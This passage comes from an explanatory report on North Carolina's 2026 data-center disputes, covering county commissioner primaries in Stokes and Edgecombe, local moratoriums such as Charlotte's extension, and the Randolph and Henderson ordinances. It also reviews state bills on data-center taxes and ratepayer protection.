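After the primary, Public Radio East reported that only a write-in campaign could keep Batts off the board in November. On election day, *Voters in Edgecombe County will decide Clerk of Superior Court, District Attorney* (Weston, 2026) highlighted the county's court and legislative races but no contest for commissioner. Batts therefore almost certainly won. New county commissioners normally take office on the first Monday in December, which is December 7 in 2026.

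The developer has withdrawn and the moratorium runs until August 2028, so the main fight will be over when he takes office. He will have one of seven votes on the permanent rules and on any new offer for the Kingsboro land. The primary may have had more effect than his votes will, because the other commissioners had already seen a colleague lose badly when they scheduled a hearing on a moratorium in June.

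### Stokes County's primary

On January 12, 2026, commissioners in Stokes County, which has about 45,000 residents, voted 3–2 to rezone about 1,845 acres along the Dan River near Walnut Cove for Project Delta, a hyperscale campus expected to cost $10 billion. They also added data centers to the uses the county's zoning ordinance permits.

The planning board had recommended denial in December. Planning director Eric Nance had recommended approval, Business North Carolina reported, because he thought the project fit the economic development goals in the county's 2035 land-use plan. Opponents cited the same plan in the *Petition for Moratorium on ALL Data Center Development in Stokes County, NC*, saying it designated the land for conservation. They also said Commissioner Keith Wood had dismissed residents as "outside noise."

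Hundreds of people who could not fit into the January meeting booed from outside as the commissioners signaled their approval, according to WFAE. Commissioner Sonya Cox, who voted yes, said residents wanted more deputies, a new hospital, and water and sewer lines, but "nobody wants to make a sacrifice to get those things." Commissioner Rick Morris also voted yes, because of the revenue.

The Republican primary for three of the board's five seats came seven weeks later. Cox and Wayne Barneycastle, both Republicans, had won the other two in 2024, when, according to Branch Politics' *Stokes County Commissioner*, they were the only candidates. The Republican primary therefore usually decides who wins in Stokes.

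*Data center approval looms over Stokes County primary results* reports that both incumbents who ran in March lost and that Morris came last of eight (Laissle, 2026). Mike Marshall led with 4,560 votes, followed by Ronnie Mendenhall with 2,820 and Josh Bohannon with 2,181, according to Branch Politics' *Stokes County Commissioner, Republican Primary*. That page appears to list Marshall twice, which lowers everyone's percentage. A Stokes County GOP newsletter (2026) gives the winners' shares as 25.4%, 15.7% and 12.2%.

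Those shares imply about 17,950 votes in total. Six of the eight candidates took about 15,050 of them, so Morris, in last place, had at most about 1,450, or 8%. With three seats to fill, each voter could choose up to three people, so the share of voters who chose him could be higher than 8%, but no more than about a quarter.

Some voters told Laissle that the data center was the reason. One, who had grown up hunting on the land, said the candidates who lost did so "100% because of that." Another said people were thinking about the commissioners' decision when they voted. These interviews show that the issue influenced some voters, but they may overstate its effect, because people in Walnut Cove will tend to cite the data center when a reporter asks about it.

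How the other defeated incumbent voted on Project Delta is less clear. Laissle identified only Morris as a supporter. If the other incumbent opposed the project, that was not enough to keep the seat, and voters were either angry at the whole board or had other complaints.

### The votes after the defeat

On March 12, nine days after the primary, residents and nonprofit groups sued the county over the January decisions. The plaintiffs included 13 residents and four nonprofits, according to Development Docket's *Stokes County, NC Voids Data Center Rezoning After Lawsuit Exposes Flawed Process* (2026), a secondhand summary. In April the commissioners voided the rezoning and the text amendment, and the county acknowledged that it had not given the public notice state law requires.

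The lawsuit was about procedure, so the commissioners could correct the procedure and vote again. On July 13 they voted 3–2 to add data centers to the zoning ordinance and rejected a six-month moratorium that the planning board had recommended. (The Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026), whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, put the vote on a Tuesday in a press release. July 13 was a Monday, and that is the date in the group's own timeline, *What is going on with data centers in Stokes County, North Carolina?*.)

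The three commissioners who were in favor in January were in favor again, with little discussion, according to the Southern Coalition for Social Justice. Every resident who commented was against. The coalition objected that the amendments had no rules on setbacks, water use or fire safety. The amendments were stricter than the January version in one respect. The January version allowed data centers by right, while the July version allows them only in conditional heavy manufacturing districts, so the commissioners still have to approve each project.

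Project Delta therefore went through the rezoning process a second time. The planning board voted 5–2 in August to recommend denial, WFAE reported. The commissioners listened to hours of comments at a hearing in early September. WHQR's *Stokes residents make final case ahead of data center vote* (2026) quotes supporter Gary Wilkins, who said the tax revenue could transform a county that was losing population and income. "Yes" signs had also begun to appear beside the "no" signs along the roads.

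The commissioners approved the rezoning on September 14, again by 3–2. Every resident who spoke just before the decision opposed the rezoning, while the commissioners in favor pointed to millions of dollars in new tax revenue, according to WFDD's *Stokes County votes clear the way for massive, controversial data center* (2026).

On November 23, the Stokes County commissioners approved a 15-year agreement for Project Delta, although residents had asked them to leave it to the incoming board, whose new members were due to take office two weeks later (Laissle, 2026, *Stokes County commissioners approve 15-year agreement for Project Delta*).

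#### What an election can't do in nine months

A commissioner who loses a March primary stays in office until December with full voting power. In Stokes, no sitting commissioner was on the November ballot. Cox and Barneycastle had two years left in their terms, the two incumbents who ran in the primary had lost, and the fifth commissioner had not run. Opponents could still fill the meetings, but they could no longer threaten to vote against a sitting commissioner that fall.

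The three commissioners probably acted because they believed their argument about revenue, not out of spite or indifference. They had voted the same way in January, when two incumbents still had a primary ahead of them. Voters had also elected them to serve until December, and a county can't stop making decisions for nine months because some of its commissioners have lost.

A 15-year agreement is harder to defend on those grounds than an ordinary vote, because it binds the candidates who won. State law lets a local government sign a development agreement that generally protects a project from later changes in local rules. If the Project Delta agreement is one of these, the new commissioners will have little room to impose stricter limits on noise or water. They would have had difficulty reversing the rezoning anyway, because the 2024 down-zoning law requires the owner's consent.

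Voters in Stokes replaced a majority of the board but still did not stop the project. In Edgecombe, one primary defeat came before the board had committed to a sale, and the commissioners later adopted a moratorium. Much of the difference is due to timing, because an approval is much harder to undo than a refusal.

### Rowan County's open seats

Rowan County's Republicans also had three seats to fill on March 3. Branch Politics' *Rowan County Commissioner, Republican Primary* lists 11 candidates. Karla Foster Leonard won 6,444 votes (18.7%), Jason Scott Hinson 5,756 (16.7%) and Daniel R. Lancaster 5,107 (14.8%). Mike Julian was fourth with 3,876.

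The primary was not a vote on data centers, because the petition and the complaints over Long Ferry Road reached the commissioners in mid-March, about two weeks after the primary and three months after filing closed. Voters also appear to have had no sitting commissioner to vote against among the 11 candidates. Greg Edds, Jim Greene and Craig Pierce, who all took part in decisions about the site or the moratorium, were not on the list.

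The nominees were strong favorites in November because Rowan County is heavily Republican. If all three won, most members of the new board had no part in the zoning at Long Ferry Road. The new board will take office with about five months left on the moratorium and will decide whether the county writes permanent rules before it ends.

### Rural Hall and the November swing

Rural Hall's mayor, Terry Bennett, and one council member lost their seats in November (Laissle, 2026, *Rural Hall voters unseat mayor, council member after data center dispute*). The town council had dropped its opposition to the data center, Project Iron Spur, in June. Forsyth County ended the project in July by refusing the rezoning, so anyone who voted against Bennett over the data center was judging the council's reversal, not trying to stop construction.

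The timing and the anger at the June meeting make the dispute a likely cause. But Bennett had not been a safe incumbent. WFDD's *Municipal election results across Piedmont* reported that in an earlier election he beat a council colleague, Susan Gordon, by only 52% to 47%.

Rural Hall's voters were also filling in a much longer ballot, because the North Carolina General Assembly had moved the town's elections from odd-numbered years to the general election in even-numbered years. General elections draw people who would skip a town election, including some who know little about the council. The legislature also provided for candidates to be nominated in the same way as county officers, so party loyalty may have played a part.

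Democrats won control of two nearby county commissions. In Forsyth County, Marsie West beat the Republican Chris Parker, giving Democrats control for the first time in years (Laissle, *Democrats win majority on Forsyth County commission*, 2026). In Cabarrus County, which borders Rowan, Democrats won all three open seats and took control for the first time in more than three decades (WSOC-TV, *Democratic candidates sweep open seats on Cabarrus County Commission*, 2026).

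Neither change is good evidence that data centers decided the vote. Forsyth's old board had declined to consider a moratorium, but it had already rejected Project Iron Spur, so opponents of data centers had less reason to vote it out. When a party gains in several counties at once, the most likely cause is an issue that voters in all of them cared about, such as national politics or the economy.

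### Whether data centers caused the March defeats

National swings are less of a problem in a primary, because candidates of the same party run against each other. But incumbents lose primaries for many reasons, and several lost on March 3 in places where data centers were not the main issue.

Cherokee County is the most useful comparison. Two incumbent Republicans ran for commissioner there, and both lost. Cal Stiles finished second of three, behind Jeana Conley, a retired school superintendent who won 52.8% of the vote. Dan Eichenbaum finished last of three active candidates, with 18.4%. Cherokee Scout's *Voters toss incumbents in Cherokee County elections* (2026) does not mention data centers, and reports that two other incumbents lost in 2024.

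The comparison is imperfect because the county has the noisy data center at Marble and its commissioners had let their moratorium lapse. Some voters may have remembered that. Still, Marble had been running for years, and the local newspaper evidently didn't think it worth mentioning in its story on the race.

| Republican or Democratic primary | Result for incumbents | Data center dispute before the vote |
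|---|---|---|
| Edgecombe, District 6 (D) | Boswell lost with 32.5% | Proposed site in the district |
| Stokes, three seats (R) | Both lost, Morris in last place | Project approved in January |
| Cherokee, District 1 (R) | Stiles lost, second of three | Older complaints about Marble |
| Cherokee, District 4 (R) | Eichenbaum lost with 18.4% | Older complaints about Marble |
| Rowan, three seats (R) | None appears to have run | Not yet widely known |

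Dan Brummitt, an incumbent in Vance County, trailed his Republican challenger 157 votes to 187. WIZS's *March 2026 primary election coverage* (2026) treated that margin as firm. Residents there suspected that a developer wanted 40 acres for a data center, but no one had announced a project. WHQR (2026) reported upsets in commissioner primaries in Brunswick and Pender Counties, near Wilmington, though many incumbents in that region survived.

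These defeats make the Stokes result less surprising. Two incumbents also lost on the same day in Cherokee County, one of them badly, though there was no new project to fight over. Turnout doesn't suggest an unusual voter backlash either. It was 24.02% in Stokes, according to the Stokes County GOP, and 22.79% in Cherokee (Foster, 2026). Both counties also had contested Republican primaries for sheriff.

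Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would compare how often all incumbent commissioners with primary challengers lost in counties with and without a data center dispute. Data centers very probably decided the Edgecombe race. In Stokes they almost certainly reduced Morris's vote, but he might have lost anyway.

### What the state poll adds

In an Elon University poll of 800 North Carolinians, which Public Radio East reported in spring 2026, 44% opposed having a data center in their community, 24% supported it and 32% were unsure. Opposition was the most common answer across age, gender, education and income groups.

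A sample of 800 has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, so the lead for opponents is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The poll found about one supporter of a local data center for every two opponents, while all but one speaker in Swain County favored a moratorium. Commissioners who took their hearings as a sign of public opinion were right that opponents outnumbered supporters, but they greatly overestimated the gap.

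Opposition varied widely by party, at 55% among Democrats, 48% among independents and 35% among Republicans. Another 36% of Republicans were in favor. If about a third of the sample was Republican, the margin of error for that group would be around 6 points, so the one-point gap is effectively a tie.

The poll fits the result in Edgecombe better than the one in Stokes. Batts ran in a Democratic primary, and most Democrats statewide already opposed data centers. Morris lost among Republicans, who had no clear preference in the poll. Voters may feel differently about a project on 1,845 acres they know than about data centers in general, or Morris may have lost partly for reasons unrelated to Project Delta. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measured whether people were opposed and not how much weight they gave the issue when voting.

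Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Public Radio East that part of the opposition comes from distrust of AI, although most new data centers support ordinary cloud software such as email. He may be right about some of the people polled, but distrust of AI is a weaker explanation for Edgecombe, where Batts said voters had mainly raised unanswered questions about the Kingsboro proposal.

### Opponents in both parties

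Local opposition crossed party lines, despite the split in the poll. Batts ran as a Democrat, and Republican primary voters rejected Morris. Rowan's Republican board and Orange County's Democratic one voted for moratoriums a day apart. At the July hearing in Stokes, resident Cindi Olofsson told the commissioners that the people in the room would probably disagree on almost any other issue.

By the fall, candidates in New Hanover County, which includes Wilmington, also had to address data centers, which had become a central topic for voters (Alonso, 2026, *Data Centers emerge as key election issue as New Hanover County Commissioners*). In Lee County, which had chosen new rules over a moratorium, Mark Mansfield told the commissioners before a crowd of more than 200 that residents were getting ready to vote them out. Mansfield, a third-generation landowner on Lower Moncure Road, had never spoken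 at a public meeting before (Townes, 2026, *I’ve Had Enough*).

By mid-September, both major candidates for the US Senate, Democrat Roy Cooper and Republican Michael Whatley, had also spoken out on data centers (Ramsey, 2026, *Will backlash to data centers, Flock cameras impact NC’s US Senate race?*).

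## What follows a pause: permanent rules, extensions and state bills

Most of the moratoriums end in 2027, and newly elected officials will make many of the decisions about what follows. A local government can adopt permanent rules, extend its pause, or let it expire, in which case developers who waited can apply under the old ordinance. Henderson County used a 60-day pause on cryptocurrency mining in 2023 to write rules, and has since moved to apply them to data centers. Charlotte extended its data center moratorium in October 2026. Madison County's 2023 pause on mining expired, apparently with nothing to replace it.

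Some counties adopt rules without first pausing development. Davidson County, which borders Rowan, adopted stricter data center rules and rejected a moratorium in late October, after hours of debate and heated public comment (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*).

### Charlotte's extension

Charlotte's city council unanimously approved a 150-day moratorium on June 8, 2026. The campaign for it began over two planned data centers in the east of the city. Thomae reported that the local branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation knocked on doors near one of them and found that many residents hadn't heard of the project. The moratorium stopped neither project, because it covered only new applications.

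Unlike Orange County, Charlotte already had a definition of data centers. Its unified development ordinance calls them "telecommunications and data storage facilities," a category that includes both telephone switching systems and server farms. Staff could therefore classify an application, but the city wanted time to study noise, infrastructure and environmental effects before accepting more applications.

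Charlotte planned to spend the first 75 days of its moratorium on research and the other 75, ending November 5, on proposing any changes to the city code and holding a hearing and vote on them. On September 28, about halfway through the second period, the city council instead scheduled a hearing on extending the moratorium. It held the hearing on October 12 and approved the extension on October 26. The moratorium can now last until October 18, 2027, a total of 497 days, which is more than three times the original length.

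To defend the extension in court, Charlotte would need to show both progress on its original plan and new facts. The city can show that it did much of the research. It held six public engagement sessions, set up a task force, and worked with the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, on a report about the effects of data centers. That report is probably the city's best evidence of new facts. Its progress on drafting looks weaker, because it plans to use the extension to hire a consultant for "detailed mitigation requirements and policy language," which suggests it had little finished text when the second period was ending.

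If the state's largest city could not finish in 150 days, Greensboro and Raleigh may also need more than the roughly six months they chose.

### Other moratoriums since May

More than 30 local governments paused data centers after February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. The company blog TradesmenUp cites a North State Journal count of 14 counties and 20 municipalities in early September, up from 11 and 17 a month earlier.

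WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026) gives end dates for moratoriums in the Triangle, the region around Raleigh, Durham and Chapel Hill. The moratorium in Wendell, a town east of Raleigh, is the first of these to expire, at the end of December 2026.

| Place | Length | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Greensboro | 180 days | Mid-February 2027 |
| Raleigh | Six months | April 6, 2027 |
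| City of Durham | About a year | May 2027 |
| Durham County | Nine months | May 2027 |
| Harnett County | One year | May 2027 |
| Boiling Spring Lakes | One year | June 2027 |
| Davie County | One year | July 2027 |
| Charlotte | 150 days, then extended | By October 18, 2027 |
| Cary | 18 months | February 2028 |

Several of these governments acted as a precaution, as Orange and Swain Counties had. The coastal town of Boiling Spring Lakes had no proposals to consider. Its manager, Gordon Hargrove, told Thomae that the town wanted "the opportunity to say if and how we want them." WFAE's *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Davie's commissioners voted unanimously at a packed meeting, where Commissioner Mark Jones pointed out that theirs is one of the state's smallest counties.

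Durham County passed its moratorium 4–1, and Nida Allam cast the only no vote because she thought it was too weak. The moratorium exempts data centers under 100,000 square feet that use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. A 100,000-square-foot building would have a capacity of about 14 to 17 MW at the power densities of Edged's data center in Arizona and Flexential's proposal in Salisbury. The exemption is probably narrow, because most data centers of any size rely on diesel for backup.

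Durham County matched its moratorium's end date to the city's, which makes sense because a developer can sometimes move a project across the city line. In Rowan County, Salisbury's council opened the way for Flexential's application four weeks after the county commissioners adopted their moratorium. Developers in the Triangle can also consider neighboring Johnston, Person and Franklin Counties, which had no moratorium on WFAE's list.

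### What the permanent rules contain

A data center ordinance first has to define a data center. Henderson County's *LDC Text Amendment* (2026), a draft that went to the county commissioners on July 15, sets the threshold at 4,000 square feet, which covers nearly everything larger than an office server room. A building that size might draw a little over half a megawatt. The main state bill applies only at 100 MW or more, which would take roughly 580,000 to 730,000 square feet at the same power densities. It would not cover Flexential's 55 MW building in Salisbury.

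The ordinance must also set out who decides. Commissioners can refuse a conditional rezoning much more freely than a special use permit.

In early August 2026, Randolph County's commissioners chose conditional zoning for all data centers. They had no pending application and did not adopt a moratorium. Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026) describes the rules, which differ sharply from Henderson's draft.

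| Subject | Henderson County draft | Randolph County rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Major site plan review, with no conditional rezoning | Conditional zoning, with a hearing and vote every time |
| Distance | 100-foot setback, and two miles from homes, schools, parks and similar places | Study of effects on homes, schools and similar places within 1,000 feet of outdoor equipment |
| Noise | 50 decibels | 60 decibels or the level before construction, whichever is greater |
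| Water | No specific rule | Closed-loop cooling, with daily use disclosed |
| Operation | Closed from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. and on Sundays | Generators only for outages and up to four hours of testing a month |
| Closure | No specific rule | Financial guarantee for removal costs plus 10% |

#### Henderson's two-mile rule

Henderson County's draft would make a data center almost impossible to build, because it would allow no homes within two miles except on the developer's own property. A circle with that radius covers about 12.6 square miles. The county has about 116,000 people on roughly 373 square miles of land, so an average circle of that size would contain around 3,900 residents.

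Even if a developer found such a site, the draft would allow it to operate only 15 hours a day, six days a week, or 90 of the week's 168 hours, which is too few for a data center to serve its purpose. A cryptocurrency mine can shut down overnight and lose only income, but a data center that runs a hospital's records or a bank's payments has to operate continuously.

The hours seem to be left over from the 2023 rules, which the county wrote for cryptocurrency mines. Staff said the amendment clarifies that those rules also cover data centers. This could help the county in court, because the 2023 rules came before the state's down-zoning law. But the draft defines a data center as a facility for purposes other than cryptocurrency mining, so an owner could argue that the county was restricting a different use.

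#### Randolph's studies and limits

Randolph's rules seem easier for a developer to comply with. They require a lot of information, but some of it has little effect on what the county allows. Before construction, a licensed acoustic engineer must measure the background noise, including its frequencies and any steady tones. The finished data center can be as loud as that background or 60 decibels, whichever is greater. At a rural site with a background of 35 decibels, the limit is still 60, so the measurement gives the neighbors no extra protection. Changing "greater" to "lower" would have made the rule far stricter, perhaps too strict for any large data center to meet.

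Brian Munley, a physician who spoke at the hearing, warned that sound surveys often leave out low frequencies. The required study addresses that complaint, but the limit is a single decibel figure, so a low-frequency hum could show up clearly in the engineer's report and still be legal.

The water rule has a similar gap. Several speakers doubted that "closed-loop" systems were really closed, and a system with that label can still have an evaporative tower outside. Randolph requires the developer to disclose daily water use but does not appear to cap it. The commissioners vote on each project, so they could use the disclosure to negotiate a cap.

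The generator rule is stronger. Four hours of testing a month comes to 48 hours a year, about what Flexential said it needed in Salisbury. A developer must also connect to the electric grid before receiving a final certificate of occupancy. That would block a plan like the one for Project Delta in Stokes County, which was to run on generators first.

Randolph also requires financial security for demolition and cleanup, and the owner must update it every five years. The county treats a data center as abandoned after 12 months without operation unless the owner shows that it intends to resume.

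Limits on electricity use are harder to write. Durham County commissioner Larissa Williamson said her county would struggle to check whether a data center was using more than it had certified, because "we have no enforcement powers over the electrical usage." A county can at least ask for a letter confirming that the utility has enough power, as Edgecombe does.

### Why counties don't simply ban data centers

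More than 30 people spoke at the Randolph hearing, and most opposed data centers under any conditions. Speakers repeatedly asked why the commissioners didn't just prohibit data centers. County attorney Ben Morgan replied that the board could pass a ban, "but I think that is likely to be overturned by a court."

North Carolina counties have only the powers that the legislature gives them. Those powers probably don't include prohibiting a lawful use throughout a county, as Pasquotank's county manager warned, so Clay County's ban could be challenged on that ground.

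A rule that nobody can meet is in effect a ban, and a judge could reasonably see Henderson's two-mile separation and Sunday closing requirements that way if a data center company challenged them. The county would have a better case if it could identify land where the rules allowed a data center, or explain why it needed two miles when the noise limit already protected neighbors.

Morgan said Randolph's strategy was to be as restrictive as the law allows. When a resident asked what wording would achieve that and survive in court, Morgan offered none and replied, "That's what we're trying to do."

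Conditional zoning is probably the closest a county can safely come to a ban. The ordinance recognizes data centers as a use, but the commissioners can turn down each proposal, as Forsyth's did with Project Iron Spur. It works best where the county never allowed data centers before. Randolph added them to its zoning code in April 2024 during a routine update. If any district has allowed them since without a rezoning, a landowner there could argue that requiring one now is a down-zoning.

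Randolph benefited from acting before anyone applied, because a developer who files now can't use permit choice to claim the looser rules that applied before August.

### What the legislature passed

State lawmakers considered several data center bills in 2026 and enacted one significant change, to the sales tax. In the spring, Republicans Donnie Loftis and Bill Ward and Democrat Pricey Harrison filed House Bill 1213 (North Carolina General Assembly, *Protect Taxpayers and Consumers*, 2026) to repeal the data center exemptions. The bill went to the House Finance Committee on May 5.

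The legislature passed a narrower repeal in the state budget. Governor Stein signed the budget on July 7, ending the sales tax exemption for electricity but keeping those for servers and other equipment, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026). Data centers now pay 7% sales tax on their electricity, starting with billing periods that began on or after August 6. They must also report the tax they paid each quarter, which should give the state a much better idea of their electricity spending.

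The state expected the change to raise $21.4 million for its General Fund in the 2026–27 fiscal year, Carolina Journal reported. A single 900 MW campus could owe about $31 million a year. The remaining equipment exemptions can be worth even more to a company.

Stein wanted to end all the exemptions by 2032. The Data Center Coalition replied that this would signal that the state was "closed for business," according to *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan* (Skibell, 2026). The coalition's Dan Diorio had used the same phrase about local moratoriums.

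Republican leaders were open to cutting data centers' tax exemptions further. WFDD (2026) reported that Senate leader Phil Berger supported discussing further cuts because the exemptions were meant to boost an industry that now attracts huge investment anyway. House Speaker Destin Hall said data centers "ought to pay the same tax as any other business." Hall's home county, Caldwell, includes Google's Lenoir data center.

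### The bills that stalled

House Bill 1063, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer and Resource Protection Act* (2026), is sometimes described as a tax repeal. It would also require on-site clean power, cost-based electricity rates and public disclosures from large data centers, and would limit state and local incentives. According to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1063 (2025-2026)*, operators would need a state certificate showing that the data center would not raise other customers' electricity, water or sewer bills.

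The North Carolina General Assembly's *Legislative Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that the bill would bring the General Fund $15.5 million in 2026–27, rising to $33.2 million by 2030–31. The bill went to the House Rules Committee in April and was still in its first edition when legislative staff wrote the estimate in August.

Senate Bill 730 advanced further. The House passed it 69–44 on June 3 and sent it back to the Senate, where it has been in the Rules Committee since June 8, according to the North Carolina General Assembly. Representative Matthew Winslow, one of its authors, said it would protect families and small businesses by "making data centers pay their fair share," as reported in WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026).

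The North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), as the bill is called, would impose several requirements on data centers of 100 MW or more:

- Developers would study the noise at homes and schools within 500 feet before receiving a rezoning or permit.
- State rules would prohibit evaporation as a primary method of cooling.
- Power contracts would include minimum bills and protections for other customers if the data center closed or defaulted.
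- Local governments could not offer economic development incentives.

The bill sets no decibel limit. Local officials would use the noise study to check compliance with their own ordinances, "if any." In a county with few rules, such as Swain, the study could document a problem without giving the commissioners a way to prevent it.

The ban on incentives would stop new agreements like the one that gave Google decades of tax relief in Lenoir. In May, WFAE reported a concern that the ban could also prevent projects already under discussion from being completed. The version the House passed in June protects signed agreements and projects that have at least one local or state approval. A company that is still negotiating and has neither would lose its chance at an incentive.

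No bill to override local moratoriums appears to have advanced. Senate Bill 730 expressly leaves existing local zoning authority in place. House Bill 1189, from the sponsors of the short tax repeal, proposed a two-year statewide moratorium on state and local permits for data centers of 100 MW or more, starting on August 1, 2026, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1189 (2025-2026)* (2026). Researchers would have had until December 2027 to report on the power grid, water, noise and property values. The bill never left the House Rules Committee.

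### Statewide rules or local control

Business groups mainly want predictability. "Capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome," Gary Salamido, president of the North Carolina Chamber, told Carolina Journal. He said a patchwork of federal, state and local rules makes investment harder. He has a point about moratoriums, because companies can adapt to strict rules more easily than to rules that might change while they are buying land. Still, a short moratorium that ends with a clear ordinance could leave companies better off than keeping an old ordinance that doesn't mention data centers.

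Republican representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely argued in an April opinion piece that data centers blocked in North Carolina would go to Virginia or overseas, taking jobs and tax revenue with them. They also asked whether people wanted data from their phones and doorbells stored in China. The concern about losing projects is reasonable, since nearby states compete for them. The concern about China seems far-fetched, because a company that can't build in Davie County is much more likely to try Georgia than China.

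Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in Raleigh, doubted that local moratoriums would have much practical effect. Few places have enough power, transmission lines, water and land for a large data center, and many that adopted a pause probably don't. Where a site is viable, he said, a pause may delay the project or move it to a neighboring county or town without reducing the demand for electricity. He would rather let large users build or buy their own power so that they bear the risk.

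His argument is strongest on electricity. A household in Hillsborough pays for Duke's power plants wherever the data centers are, so the town council can't protect it from that expense by refusing a data center. The state is also better placed to decide tax exemptions, since counties that compete for the same project have a reason to offer too much.

The case for a statewide standard is weaker on land use. Hillsborough's mayor, Mark Bell, said the town's limited water and sewer capacity could not support a hyperscale data center. A statewide standard would be unlikely to account for such limits in one town, or for how quiet a particular road is at night. Moving a project to a neighboring county or town can also be an improvement if the new site is an industrial park with few homes nearby, though the people who live there may disagree.

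Senate Bill 730 roughly follows this division. The state would handle power contracts and cooling, and local boards would keep control of zoning. The bill would not give the Chamber the uniformity it wants, because Randolph could keep its 1,000-foot study area alongside the state's 500 feet, and Salisbury would still write its own rules for a 55 MW building.

The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new legislature convenes in January 2027, and supporters would then have to file it again. Randolph's commissioners plan to hold a separate hearing on data centers once the bill is resolved, or sooner if a developer applies.
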